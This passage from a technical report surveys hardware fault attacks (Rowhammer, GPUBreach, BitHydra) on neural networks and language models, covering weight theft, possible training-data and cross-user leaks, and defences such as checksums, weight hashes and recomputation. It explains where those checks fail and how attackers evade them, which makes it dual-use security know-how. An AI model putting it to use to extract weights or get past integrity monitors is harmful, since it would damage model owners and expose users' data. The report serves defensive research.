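Refresh-based mitigations are meant to prevent the flips, without which the attacker learns nothing. Memory chips regularly restore the charge in their cells, and a chip with such a mitigation also detects heavily used rows and restores their neighbours early. But a chip can track only a limited number of rows, and since 2020 attackers have got past the tracking by mixing in accesses to decoy rows. Tol and colleagues found flips in all six DDR4 chips they tested. The averages ranged from 2 to 109 flips per four-kilobyte page, so results from one chip are a poor guide to another. Newer designs count the accesses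 to every row instead of sampling them, which should remove the weakness, though the overhead on GPUs is still unclear.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) slows this attack considerably but doesn't prevent the leak. It repairs a single flip before the attacker can read the wrong value, but on ordinary servers the repair causes a delay that the attacker can measure. According to TechBeacon, Kwong's team used this delay to read bits from ECC memory at 0.64 bits per second with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. At that speed, reading the top bits of ResNet-18's weights would take more than six months, and over a quarter of them would be wrong.

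On an NVIDIA A6000, the GPUThor team found that a repair didn't delay individual reads but raised their program's total running time from 4.5 to 7.6 milliseconds. Hiding the GPU's repair counter from ordinary users would therefore still leave running time as a signal that a repair had happened.

The operator can also use the counter to detect the attack. Reading ResNet-18's top bits with ECC on would cause millions of repairs, so an alert on a sudden rise in the count should expose the attack early. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, so the operator has to respond to the initial rise.

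### DDR5 and GPU memory

DeepSteal's test machine used memory two generations older than today's DDR5. DDR5 chips have built-in error correction, but attacks such as Phoenix (2026) have still flipped bits in them, and ECC.fail (2025) did the same on DDR4 servers with ECC. Those attacks corrupt data, but no one appears to have read a network's weights from DDR5 through neighbouring cells. The built-in correction should make this harder by repairing most single flips before the attacker can see them.

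Rowhammer has also been used to expose a language model's weights on a GPU, but by a different method. GPUBreach corrupts a page table, the record of which memory each program may use, so that the attacker can read other programs' memory directly. Lin and colleagues used it to take weights from a running language-model server on an A6000 with ECC switched off. When they used the same access to look for cryptographic keys, they scanned about 47 GB of GPU memory in less than five minutes, whereas DeepSteal needed at least ten days to read one bit per weight from a small classifier.

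As of September 2026, no one seems to have published a case of reading model weights on a GPU through faults in neighbouring cells. Bit flips in GPU memory do depend on the data stored there, however. In the GPUThor experiments, more than half of the flips occurred when the vulnerable row held only ones and the hammered row only zeros. Lin and colleagues suggest that this dependence could reveal the contents of neighbouring rows, but they leave this to future research.

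Lin and colleagues caused too few bit flips in *GPUHammer* for such an attack. But in the GPUThor experiments, about 0.0044% of cells flipped in the worst-affected card, an A5000, which is roughly a quarter of the share in DeepSteal's test machine. A shortage of weak cells is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out the attack on that card.

The same team found no flips on several other GPUs, including the L4, the L40 and the A30, which has HBM2 stacked memory. They caution that a more sophisticated attack may still cause flips on these cards.

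An attacker who can flip bits on a GPU would normally choose GPUBreach's method because it is much faster than reading weights through neighbouring cells. The slower method would become more attractive if manufacturers protected page tables with integrity checks, which would stop GPUBreach but not an attacker who flips bits only in their own data.

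## Whether faults expose training data or other users' data

Weights are not the only thing a fault could expose. The training data may contain private details, and a running service holds its users' questions and answers in memory. Three separate claims about this often get mixed up:

- A fault could make a language model recite text that it memorised during training.
- An attacker who has stolen weights through faults could use them to find out what was in the training data.
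- A fault could send one user's data to another user.

Nobody seems to have shown a hardware fault making a model output its training text, and the claim that attackers could use stolen weights to expose training data is supported mostly by argument. Users' data has reached the wrong people several times, but bugs and design mistakes caused the best-known incidents, not hardware faults.

### What language models memorise

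A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If a passage occurs many times in the training text, the model may memorise it, which means learning to reproduce it word for word. The passage may contain a stranger's address or something another user typed. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report in *Position* that the major chatbot providers train on consumers' conversations unless those consumers opt out.

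*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes two ways to measure how much training data a model has memorized. Researchers can plant a random sequence, called a canary, in the training data and later check how readily the model reproduces it. They can also collect a model's outputs and look for matches in the training data. The second method gives only a lower bound, because untried prompts might reveal more.

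People can extract personal details from a model just by asking, without any hardware fault. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including judges, athletes and chief executives, and told it not to search the internet. It gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. A consistent address may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same made-up answer. People with less written about them are probably safer.

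An older result explains why faults might still matter. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model often drifted into other text, some of it copied from its training data. It copied training data about 150 times as often as in normal use, and the team collected more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI's training of the model to behave like an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. A hardware fault also pushes a model away from its normal behaviour, so it is reasonable to ask whether a fault could expose memorised text too.

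### No demonstration with a hardware fault

As of October 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv for bit flips, memorisation, membership inference and model inversion find no experiment in which a hardware fault made a model release training text. These searches can miss work published elsewhere, but recent papers on bit flips don't mention such an experiment either. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists what researchers have used Rowhammer to do to neural networks: lower their accuracy, cause chosen misclassifications, insert backdoors and steal models. According to *TFL* (2026), bit-flip attacks on language models have mostly made the output worse without controlling what the model writes.

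It isn't obvious whether a random fault would make a model more or less likely to output memorised training data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) tested several language models under noise. The later layers largely recovered, but less well on memorised passages than on other text. This suggests that a fault is more likely to disrupt the recall of memorised text than to trigger it. The question remains open, though, because the ChatGPT result depended on the model leaving its assistant role, not on better recall.

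Some evidence, however, suggests that faults could expose training data. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget particular data by training it further, which is called unlearning. Ha and colleagues cite work in which attackers recovered the data by storing the weights at lower precision, even though that change didn't target the forgotten data. Lowering the precision alters nearly every weight slightly, though, while a fault alters a few weights, sometimes by a lot. Operators who rely on unlearning have more reason than others to test what faults do, since the data may still be in the weights.

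### Bit flips that keep a model writing

The closest evidence comes from *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack meant to raise a provider's costs by making a model write for as long as the service allows. A language model stops when it produces a special end token, which has its own row of weights in the last layer. BitHydra searches that row for the few bits that, when flipped, make the end token least likely.

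Suppose a model has finished its answer and gives the end token a probability of 90%, a polite closing phrase 6%, and the start of a new question 4%. Bit flips then lower the end token's logit until its probability is almost zero. The other logits don't change, so the closing phrase and the new question keep their ratio of three to two, and their probabilities rise to about 60% and 40%.

Yan and colleagues tested ten models with between 1.5 and 16 billion weights. One to four bit flips made the responses to 90% to 100% of prompts reach the 2,048-token limit. Llama 3 with eight billion weights averaged 260 tokens per response before a single flip made it reach the limit on every prompt. The team doesn't report causing any of these flips in physical memory.

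Several of the overlong outputs contained what Yan and colleagues describe as system prompts (the hidden instructions an operator places before a conversation) or other internal metadata. In their published example, a small Qwen model explains what a computer's motherboard does. It then writes a system prompt, an instruction to work step by step, and a question about how rocks break down. It answers the question and starts again.

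Yan and colleagues treat this as a possible leak, but they also say that the model fabricates follow-up prompts in outputs of this type. Neither description seems quite right for the example. Its step-by-step instruction matches, down to a grammatical error, one that Microsoft researchers published in 2023 with their Orca training method and that public datasets have since copied. The model was probably reproducing training text, though this text is harmless and publicly available. Yan and colleagues don't compare the outputs with training data, and they leave open whether bit flips could release private passages.

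Even if such outputs contain memorised text, the flips add little to what an attacker could already get. Because BitHydra changes only the end token's logit, the damaged model writes what the intact model would write if it were prevented from stopping. Anyone running a model themselves can prevent it from stopping with a single setting. Some commercial interfaces have also allowed this through the logit bias setting that researchers used in 2024 to reconstruct hidden scores. BitHydra also assumes that the attacker knows the weights, so the attacker could search for memorised text on their own computer, where no output check would interfere.

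An attacker's own copy of the model wouldn't contain the system prompt of a particular deployment, so a leak of that prompt would give the attacker new information. A researcher would have to place a secret prompt in a running service, damage the weights and find the secret in the output to demonstrate such a leak. The published example doesn't demonstrate one, because the instruction in it could have come from training.

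An accidental fault is very unlikely to have BitHydra's effect. In the Llama model, the end token's row holds 4,096 of about eight billion weights. About one random flip in two million lands in that row, and only some of the bits there matter. Random flips elsewhere tend to do cruder damage. When Yan and colleagues flipped arbitrary bits, the model often produced NaN values or garbled symbols.

The same argument applies less well to the attack on mixture-of-experts models by Lin, Zheng and colleagues. These models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The attack flips bits in the router so that it avoids the experts most active when the model stops. This changes the calculation inside the model, so the ratios between the other tokens can change too, and the damaged model may produce text that the intact one wouldn't, even if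 the intact one were prevented from stopping. The attack made outputs up to 87 times as long, but the team measured length and usefulness, not memorised text.

A useful experiment would start with a model whose training data is public, so that researchers can look up every suspicious passage. They would count memorised passages in ordinary outputs, in outputs from the intact model with the end token forbidden, and in outputs from models with random or chosen bit flips. A fault leaks training data in a meaningful sense only if the models with bit flips produce more memorised passages per thousand tokens than the intact model with the end token forbidden. Counting passages per answer would be misleading, because longer answers have room for more memorised passages.

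Until someone runs this experiment, an operator can easily monitor the share of answers that hit the length limit. A sudden rise in that share is much easier to notice than the fault's other effects. Running the inference twice won't reveal a persistent flip in the end token's row. Checking the style of the text won't help much either, since the long outputs in *BitHydra* contained at most about two grammatical errors per hundred words. Forcing each weight back into its layer's original range is also unreliable, because between 79% and 100% of prompts still reached the limit on three models with that defence in place.

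### What stolen weights reveal about training data

An attacker could use stolen weights to learn about the training data in two ways. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was included. Model inversion attempts to reconstruct what the model has learned about a class, such as a typical image of a digit or the face of a person the model recognises.

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Suppose an image classifier usually gives the right label a probability of about 99% for its training photographs and about 80% for new ones. A photograph that scores 82% is probably new. An attacker who sees only the label "cat" can't tell the two groups apart this way, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate the exact probability and test millions of records without the owner noticing.

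How much stolen weights add to the privacy risk depends on what the service already shows. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues argued in 2019 that, under certain assumptions about training, the best possible membership attack needs only the model's loss on the record, which can be calculated from the probability the model gives the right answer. If so, an attacker who can see exact probabilities gains nothing from the weights. Suri, Zhang and Evans disputed this in 2024, arguing that the assumptions don't fit the way people usually train networks and that the weights can reveal more. The extra risk may be small for a service that displays exact scores, but it could be much larger for one that displays only labels.

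Weights recovered through faults are also rarely complete. The DeepSteal attackers had to fill the gaps by training their copy on their own images, so the copy will be unusually confident about those images, but not necessarily about the victim's training images. The stolen bits may preserve some trace of the victim's training data, but no one seems to have measured how much. Membership inference would work much better on an exact copy, such as one made with SNIFF's recovered last layer.

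Tampering with a model can make it leak more about which records it was trained on, but the known methods do so before or during training. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes attackers who alter the training code or data so that the model's outputs carry more of this information. A fault during inference occurs after training, so it cannot add information about the records to the model. It can disturb what the model has already learned, but it has no access to the records themselves.

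One simulation of model inversion examines hardware faults directly. In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) studied an experimental type of chip that stores each weight as the conductance of tiny electronic devices. Its neurons send a pulse when their accumulated input passes a threshold. The attack starts with a candidate image and adjusts it until the network classifies it as a chosen digit with high confidence. The team then scored how closely the result matched the most similar test image of that digit, with 1 meaning the images were identical.

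| Simulated fault | Accuracy of the network | Similarity of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chip's normal variation | 95.9% | 0.328 |
| Bit errors in the weights | 73.0% | 0.406 |
| Random noise in the weights | 78.9% | 0.211 |
| Shifted firing thresholds | 70.2% | 0.498 |
| Deleted pulses | 70.2% | 0.328 |

Bit errors raised the reconstruction's similarity to the original data by 23.8%, and shifted thresholds raised it by 51.8%, while random noise lowered it by 35.7%. Shifted thresholds and deleted pulses reduced accuracy by the same amount, but of the two, only shifted thresholds improved the reconstruction. An operator therefore can't judge this kind of leak by how much a fault reduces accuracy.

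These numbers don't show that a fault gives an attacker anything new. The attacker in the study already has the trained weights, and the simulation adapts the attack to each kind of fault. Such an attacker could shift the thresholds in their own copy without touching the victim's chip. The score also depends on the attack's settings. Dropping a term that keeps the image smooth raised the average from 0.323 to 0.401, almost as high as with the bit errors, although the results then varied much more between digits. The reconstructions resemble a typical member of a class, not a particular training record, but this would still be a serious leak in a face-recognition system where each class is one person.

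Sorrentino and colleagues don't compare an attacker who has the weights with one who sees only outputs. An assessor can test this on their own model by running the same membership attack three times: with only the outputs a customer sees, with a copy built from partly recovered weights, and with the true weights. If the attack works barely better with the true weights than with the outputs alone, preventing weight theft will do little to protect the people in the training data. The owner would do better to remove sensitive records before training, or to show less detailed scores if the scores expose those records.

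### A correct answer for the wrong person

A service can expose its users' data even when the model computes everything correctly. Mireshghallah and Li distinguish memorised text from leaks of whole conversations, where they class the model as "not directly involved". They give the example of more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that were exposed through public links.

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI attributed this to a bug in an open-source library that fetched data from a shared cache. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

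LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in GPU memory. It affected some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The data leaked from the small, fast working memory that programs use during a calculation. This memory worked as built, but it was not cleared between programs. On one AMD card, each query to a language model with seven billion weights leaked about 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately.

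A hardware fault could cause a similar leak, although neither of these began with one. A language-model server handles many conversations at once and keeps a table of which memory blocks belong to which conversation. If the table points to block 5 (0101 in binary) and a fault flips the third bit from the left, the table points to block 7 (0111) instead. The model may then use one user's text when answering another. A flipped bit in the number that identifies the recipient would instead send a correct answer to the wrong user.

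There seems to be no public record of an accidental hardware fault exposing training data or another user's data, though a single flipped bit might leave no trace and look like an ordinary bug. Researchers have caused a related failure on purpose with the GPUBreach attack, which corrupts a memory table and could expose users' prompts and model weights.

Repeating the inference and comparing the answers doesn't help with any of these failures. If the server mixes up the recipients after the model has finished, both runs give the same correct answer, so it passes the check and goes to the wrong person. If the mix-up happens earlier, both runs may use the wrong user's text and still produce matching answers. When another program reads the memory, the leak doesn't change the answer, so the comparison can't detect it.

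| Exposure | Cause | Check that would catch or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | software bug | compare the owner of the data with the user who asked |
| LeftoverLocals, 2024 | missing memory clearing | clear working memory between programs |
| Grok conversations, 2025 | public links | restrict who can open a shared conversation |
| Corrupted recipient number (hypothetical) | hardware fault | compare identities just before sending |
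| Corrupted memory table (GPUBreach) | deliberate hardware fault | verify the table's integrity before using it |

After the March 2023 incident, OpenAI added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. To guard against hardware faults as well, the server should attach a user identifier to each question on arrival, carry it through inference, and compare it with a separately stored copy just before sending the answer. The copy needs to be separate because two values read from the same corrupted memory cell would match even if they identified the wrong user. The server should also check the identifier when it loads the conversation into the model, because the final check won't detect another user's text in the answer.

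The choice of identifier also affects whether a fault sends one user's output to another. If a server numbers its 1,024 active conversations from 0 to 1,023, flipping any of the ten bits in a conversation's number produces the number of another active conversation. With random 128-bit identifiers, a flipped bit almost certainly produces an identifier that matches no active conversation, so the delivery fails.

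For more protection, the service can encrypt each answer as soon as the model finishes, using a key the user sent with the question. If the answer then goes to the wrong person, they can't read it. Ordinary web encryption doesn't protect against this, because the server applies it only after choosing the recipient.

To test memory clearing, an assessor can run one account's inference with a distinctive pattern in its data, then start a program under another account on the same GPU and search all the memory it can read for the pattern. The test should cover each kind of memory separately, since clearing the main memory may leave the working memory untouched. It should also include inferences that crash or that the user cancels, because the program may stop before it clears the memory.

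## Ways to check an inference

An output check compares a result with a reference, and the reference determines which faults the check can detect. Running the model twice tests all the arithmetic but assumes the stored weights are correct. Hashing the weights checks the memory that holds them but not the arithmetic. Most checks cover only part of an inference, so an operator usually has to combine several.

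### Running the model again

The simplest check runs each inference twice on the same machine and compares the scores. It works with any model but doubles the computing time. Suppose a transient fault reverses the sign of the toy classifier's first cat weight during one of the runs. The cat logit drops from 1.3 to −0.7 in that run and stays at 1.3 in the other, so the check detects the fault.

If the wrong sign is in the stored weight, both runs give −0.7 and the check passes. This is a common-cause fault, in which a single fault makes both computations produce the same wrong result. A defective chip can cause the same problem even when the memory is intact. One faulty GPU at ByteDance kept producing the same three wrong results, so two runs on it could easily have matched.

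Repeating an inference on a second processor keeps a defect in the first chip from affecting both runs. This helps with a damaged weight only if the second processor has its own copy of the model and the two copies don't come from the same damaged file. An attacker may also fault both computations. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepNcode* that a precise double fault defeats duplication, whether the computations run one after the other or on separate circuits. They cite a 2016 attack on AES that used simultaneous laser shots.

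A system that runs three copies of the inference can take a majority vote and return the right answer when one copy fails, which also avoids a visible refusal. This triples the computation. If all three processors read the same damaged memory, they would produce the same wrong answer, and the vote would not catch the error.

*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates redundancy high for detecting errors and low for hardware efficiency. An operator without the capacity to compute every answer twice could rerun a random 1% of queries on a different machine. If a persistent fault changes every answer, the reruns should reveal it after about a hundred queries, but they would almost certainly miss a transient fault aimed at a single query.

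### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a large network is matrix multiplication, and a checksum can test a multiplication without repeating it. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984 under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT).

For example, a layer might have two inputs, 3 and 2, and two outputs. The first output has weights 2 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 3.

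- first output: 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 4
- second output: 1 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 9

The outputs add up to 13. The weights in the two columns add up to 3 and 2, and multiplying these sums by the matching inputs gives the same total, 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. The two totals have to match because adding before multiplying gives the same result as adding afterwards. The table shows how several faults affect this check.

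| Fault | Outputs | Their sum | Column sums | Column sums applied to the inputs | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 9 | 13 | 3 and 2 | 13 | passes |
| First weight becomes −2, column sums stored beforehand | −8 and 9 | 1 | 3 and 2 | 13 | fails |
| First weight becomes −2, column sums recomputed afterwards | −8 and 9 | 1 | −1 and 2 | 1 | passes |
| First input becomes 5 before the multiplication | 8 and 11 | 19 | 3 and 2 | 19 | passes |
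| Errors of +2 and −2 in the outputs | 6 and 7 | 13 | 3 and 2 | 13 | passes |

When the program recomputes the column sums from the damaged weights, both sides of the comparison contain the fault and the check passes. Comparing two runs from the same memory fails for the same reason. The remedy is to calculate the column sums once, from weights known to be good, and store them where the attacker can't reach them.

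A damaged input is harder to detect than errors that cancel. A checksum tests only whether the layer multiplied correctly, so if a fault alters an activation between two layers, the second layer processes the wrong value correctly and its checksum matches. Errors that cancel can be caught with a second checksum that counts the second output twice, which should be 4 + 18 = 22 but comes out as 6 + 14 = 20.

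Storing the column sums also reduces the computation needed for the check. When a language model reads a prompt of 4,096 tokens, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs does about 69 billion multiplications, and recomputing the column sums and comparing adds roughly 0.1% to the arithmetic. But when the model writes an answer for a single user, it processes one token at a time, and the same layer does only 16.8 million multiplications per token. Recomputing the column sums means adding up all 16.8 million weights, which would take about as many operations as the multiplication. With stored sums, the check takes about 8,000 operations per token.

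### What checksums miss at low precision

Floating-point rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check has to allow for some difference. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured what the check can still detect with this tolerance in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits. Khosla set the tolerance for an estimated one false alarm per million multiplications, then flipped bits in the outputs of multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Each percentage in the table comes from 200 trials.

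| Bits inverted | Detected, one flip | Detected, four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Lower exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| Upper fraction bits | 5% | 12% |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0% | 0% |

Before collecting data, Khosla set a target of catching 90% of single exponent flips. The check caught 304 of 400, or 76%. The flips in the lowest fraction bits changed the affected output by 0.4% to 3%. A customer who sees exact logits could notice changes of that size if they occurred in the model's last layer.

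Khosla inverted bits only in the outputs, but the published settings allow an estimate for faults in the weights. All the numbers in the two matrices lay between −1 and 1, so reversing the sign of one weight changes any output by at most 2. The check adds up 4,096 outputs at a time, each with its own rounding error, and at Khosla's tolerance it fails only if the total is off by about 13 or more. A single reversed weight would therefore almost always pass, even with column sums stored in advance. SNIFF relies on this kind of fault, so checksums of this design don't reliably protect the weights of a model run in bfloat16.

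Checksums have also performed poorly on real faulty hardware. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) added a checksum to every linear layer of a transformer during training. They used 32-bit arithmetic because the standard tolerance isn't valid in bfloat16. According to Khosla, the checksums failed to flag the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines, and Ma's team attributed this to errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

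The way a program adds up the outputs also affects which faults it detects. An earlier version of Khosla's check combined all 4,096 row totals into one number for the whole multiplication, and it missed all 1,800 samples with inverted sign or fraction bits. Comparing the rows separately raised detection of single sign flips to 78%. Xie and colleagues list several published designs that compare only one total per multiplication to save hardware, so an assessor should ask which method a product uses.

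### Checksums in large language models

Many accelerators multiply 8-bit integers and add the results in 32 bits. Integer sums are exact, so the check needs no tolerance for rounding error and detects a reversed weight whenever it changes the total. Xie and colleagues designed checksum circuits for this kind of chip, called ReaLM, which added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power consumption. They simulated faults in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B by flipping bits in the results of the multiplications. The errors raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM.

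But ReaLM is built to protect accuracy. To save energy, it repeats a calculation only when the number and size of the errors are likely to affect the model's performance. Xie and colleagues found that most parts of a language model tolerate occasional large errors as well as frequent small ones. An attacker who wants to learn a weight typically causes one isolated error per run, which is the sort ReaLM is designed to ignore. The same hardware could compare the totals exactly, but it would then have to repeat more calculations. It might still miss damaged weights, because Xie and colleagues assume that the chip reads correct data from memory.

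Other recent work reduces the overhead of checking by covering larger steps at once or checking fewer layers. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, consists of two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them. Earlier methods gave each multiplication its own checksum. *Flash-ABFT*, the method in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025), uses one checksum for the whole operation, including the softmax normalisation.

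The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes two more checks. ATTNChecker builds the checksum into the attention program, reportedly with almost no delay. FT2 uses a model's behaviour on the first token to decide which layers are critical and checks only those. The survey also reports a scheme that repeats part of an inference when it detects a likely error. The scheme suppressed up to 95.33% of silent corruptions and added 4.12% to the running time on average.

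These figures suggest that an operator can check a large model's arithmetic for accidental errors with a few percent more computing. They are weaker evidence that such checks would stop deliberate errors. Checking only the critical layers makes sense when errors are random, but an attacker who knows which layers are checked can target the others. If a check suppresses 95% of corruptions, about one in twenty still gets through, so an attacker can repeat a fault until it succeeds.

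### Codes and hashes over the stored weights

A weight-integrity check compares the weights in memory with a short summary computed when the weights were known to be good. It doesn't need the model's input or output, and rounding doesn't affect it because it reads the stored bits.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps a two-bit signature of the total. One bit records whether the total, divided by 256 and rounded down, is odd or even, and the other records the same for division by 128. The toy classifier's four weights, 50, 30, −40 and 60, can form one group.

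| Change in memory | Total | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 00 |
| Top bit of 50 inverted, giving −78 | −28 | 11 |
| Top bits of 50 and −40 inverted, giving −78 and 88 | 100 | 00 |
| Lowest bit of 50 inverted, giving 51 | 101 | 00 |

Two opposite changes to weights in the same group cancel in the sum, so the check misses them. To make this less likely, Li and colleagues build each group from weights that are far apart in memory and use a secret key to decide which weights to subtract rather than add. When ten bits were flipped in ResNet-18, the check detected 9.6 of them on average. It added less than 1% to the inference time in a simulated system, and its signatures took up 5.6 KB. At the same ratio of signature size to number of weights, a model with seven billion 8-bit weights would need about 3.4 MB.

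The detection rate depends on the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues tested an attack meant to ruin accuracy. On ResNet-18, 913 of its 1,000 flips were in the top bit, and on a smaller network every flip was. Someone trying to read an 8-bit weight through SNIFF-style faults also has to invert the lower bits. If the totals are evenly spread, inverting the second-highest bit changes the signature about half the time, and inverting the lowest changes it only about one time in 128. RADAR would therefore conceal signs much better than exact values.

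*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) avoids this weakness with a hash that treats all bits alike. The program keeps a running 8-bit value. For each weight, it XORs this value with the weight and uses the result to look up the next value in a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Because every entry in the table is different, changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If an attacker changes two or more weights in a layer, the hash stays the same by chance about once in 256 times.

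HASHTAG detected every tested attack without a false alarm, added less than 1% to the running time on an embedded GPU, and needed less than 1.3 KB. It keeps the overhead low by hashing only the layers where flipped bits damage accuracy most, in some cases just one. An attacker may want to read other layers. To protect against leaks, the operator should hash every layer with secret weights, and the overhead grows in proportion to the amount hashed.

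Velčický and colleagues describe another form of partial coverage, NeuroPots, which plants decoy weights in the model and monitors only those. It adds less than 10% to the running time and at most 1.3% to memory. Monitoring a sample of the weights may work better against theft than against sabotage, because a thief has to go through thousands of weights while a saboteur needs only a few bit flips. If the monitor covers 1% of the weights and the thief can't tell which, the thief will hit a monitored weight after about a hundred attempts on average. The operator then has to stop the attack at the first alarm.

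*DeepNcode* makes it harder to turn one valid weight into another by flipping bits. It stores each weight as a longer string of bits, chosen so that any two valid strings differ in at least three places. One or two flips therefore always produce an invalid string, which the decoder can detect. For example, changing 5 (0101) to −3 (1101) takes one flip in ordinary 4-bit storage but seven with the shortest DeepNcode code.

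Encoding a model's weights multiplied the average number of bit flips an attack needed by up to 7.6 for 4-bit models and 12.4 for 8-bit models. Velčický and colleagues calculated these figures by taking attacks on unprotected models and counting the flips needed to make the same weight changes in the encoded versions. The codes make 4-bit models 75% to 125% larger and 8-bit models 50% to 75% larger. Decoding before every inference adds about 37% to the running time.

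They argue that decoding every thousand inferences is enough because Rowhammer is slow. They put the quickest attack at just over 11 seconds, but their figures, about 36 flips at 0.31 flips a second, give nearly two minutes, which strengthens the argument. But the argument concerns attacks that need many flips. Between decodings, the program presumably works from a decoded copy in memory, where a single flip still changes a weight. A thief can then query the damaged model until the next decoding replaces that copy.

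All three schemes were tested on image classifiers, and none of them checks the arithmetic. They can also miss a fault that changes a weight on its way to the processor, as the laser in the safe-error attack did. If the program reads the weight once for the hash and again for the calculation, a fault in the second read leaves the hash correct. RADAR misses fewer of these faults because it checks the weights after the processor has fetched them for the calculation, but it doesn't detect faults that occur after that check.

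### Randomised recomputation

Plain repetition does the same calculation twice, so the same defect or well-aimed fault may produce the same error both times. Randomised recomputation changes the numbers each time. To multiply an activation of 3 by a weight of 2, the program can pick a random number, say 5, calculate (3 + 5) × 2 = 16 and 5 × 2 = 10, and subtract to get 6. It then repeats this with another random number, say 7, which gives 20 − 14 = 6, and compares the two results.

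Cryptographers developed this technique for operations such as RSA signing. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) combines it with protection against power measurement. Hommes and colleagues applied it to a neural network on a microcontroller. They protected the instruction sequence that copies a byte of the image, and had the program read each byte back after storing it. When they tested it with 500 electromagnetic pulses, 107 (21.4%) triggered the check and none produced an undetected error. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such faults would go undetected.

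Protecting the microcontroller's multiply-and-add instruction turns one instruction into ten and doubles the number of registers in use, so Hommes and colleagues expect inference to become about ten times slower. A designer might accept that slowdown for one small layer but is unlikely to accept it for a whole network.

An attacker who injects two faults can defeat the method, either by forcing both calculations to the same wrong value or by corrupting one and skipping the comparison. Hommes and colleagues simulated the multiply-and-add version and found eight pairs of instructions that can be skipped without the check detecting it. They couldn't carry out a double fault in hardware because their second pulse was too weak so soon after the first, but they note that other equipment can deliver pulses closer together.

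Randomisation doesn't solve the problem of damaged memory either. If the stored weight is −2, the first calculation gives −16 + 10 = −6 and the second gives −20 + 14 = −6. The random numbers cancel as they should, but both calculations use the same wrong weight. The method is more promising for defective chips whose errors depend on the values they process, because each calculation uses different values. Hommes and colleagues tested only induced faults, so this advantage is still theoretical.

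### CheckNet

Sometimes inference runs on a device that the model's owner doesn't control. For this case, *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) presents a two-part check that the owner can perform on the returned result without running the network again.

HashCheck tests whether an output matches its input. The owner uses a fixed random formula to turn each output into a short string of bits, and trains a small network to predict that string directly from the input. If the predicted and actual strings differ in too many bits, the owner rejects the result. For AlexNet, the check took about 1% as many multiplications as a full inference and 2.9 kB of extra communication.

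CrossCheck tests whether anyone has altered a classifier's result. The owner gives a ten-class classifier 100 outputs instead of ten, secretly forms 30 sets of ten from them, and trains the last layer so that each set classifies correctly on its own. The owner then compares the labels from the 30 sets and accepts the result only if enough of them agree. Because the sets are secret, a malicious device lacks the information it needs to choose which outputs to alter to change the label.

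Comiter and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest result. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Attack by the device | MobileNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Returns random numbers | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Changes chosen outputs to alter the label | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Returns a valid result for another input | 0.88 | 0.87 |

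The last attack is the hardest to detect because all the sets have the same genuine result, and only HashCheck can show that this result belongs to a different input.

The tests didn't include hardware faults, and CheckNet seems poorly suited to small ones. HashCheck ignores small changes in the output by design. Each output belongs to three of the 30 sets on average, so a reversed weight in the last layer would usually affect no more than a few votes. A fault in an earlier layer can be a common-cause fault, shifting all the sets in the same direction. If the device's owner is the attacker, CheckNet can protect the integrity of an answer but not the weights, because the attacker sees the output before the model's owner can reject it.

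### Plausibility tests on the output

The checks that need the least computation test only whether an output looks reasonable. One verifies that the class probabilities add up to one. It can detect a fault that changes a probability after softmax has calculated it, for instance from 82% to 32%.

Checking that the probabilities add up to 100% can't detect a wrong weight. Reversing the sign of the toy classifier's first cat weight gives logits of −0.7 for "cat" and −0.2 for "dog". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 38% and 62%, which still add up to 100% because softmax scales any scores to that total.

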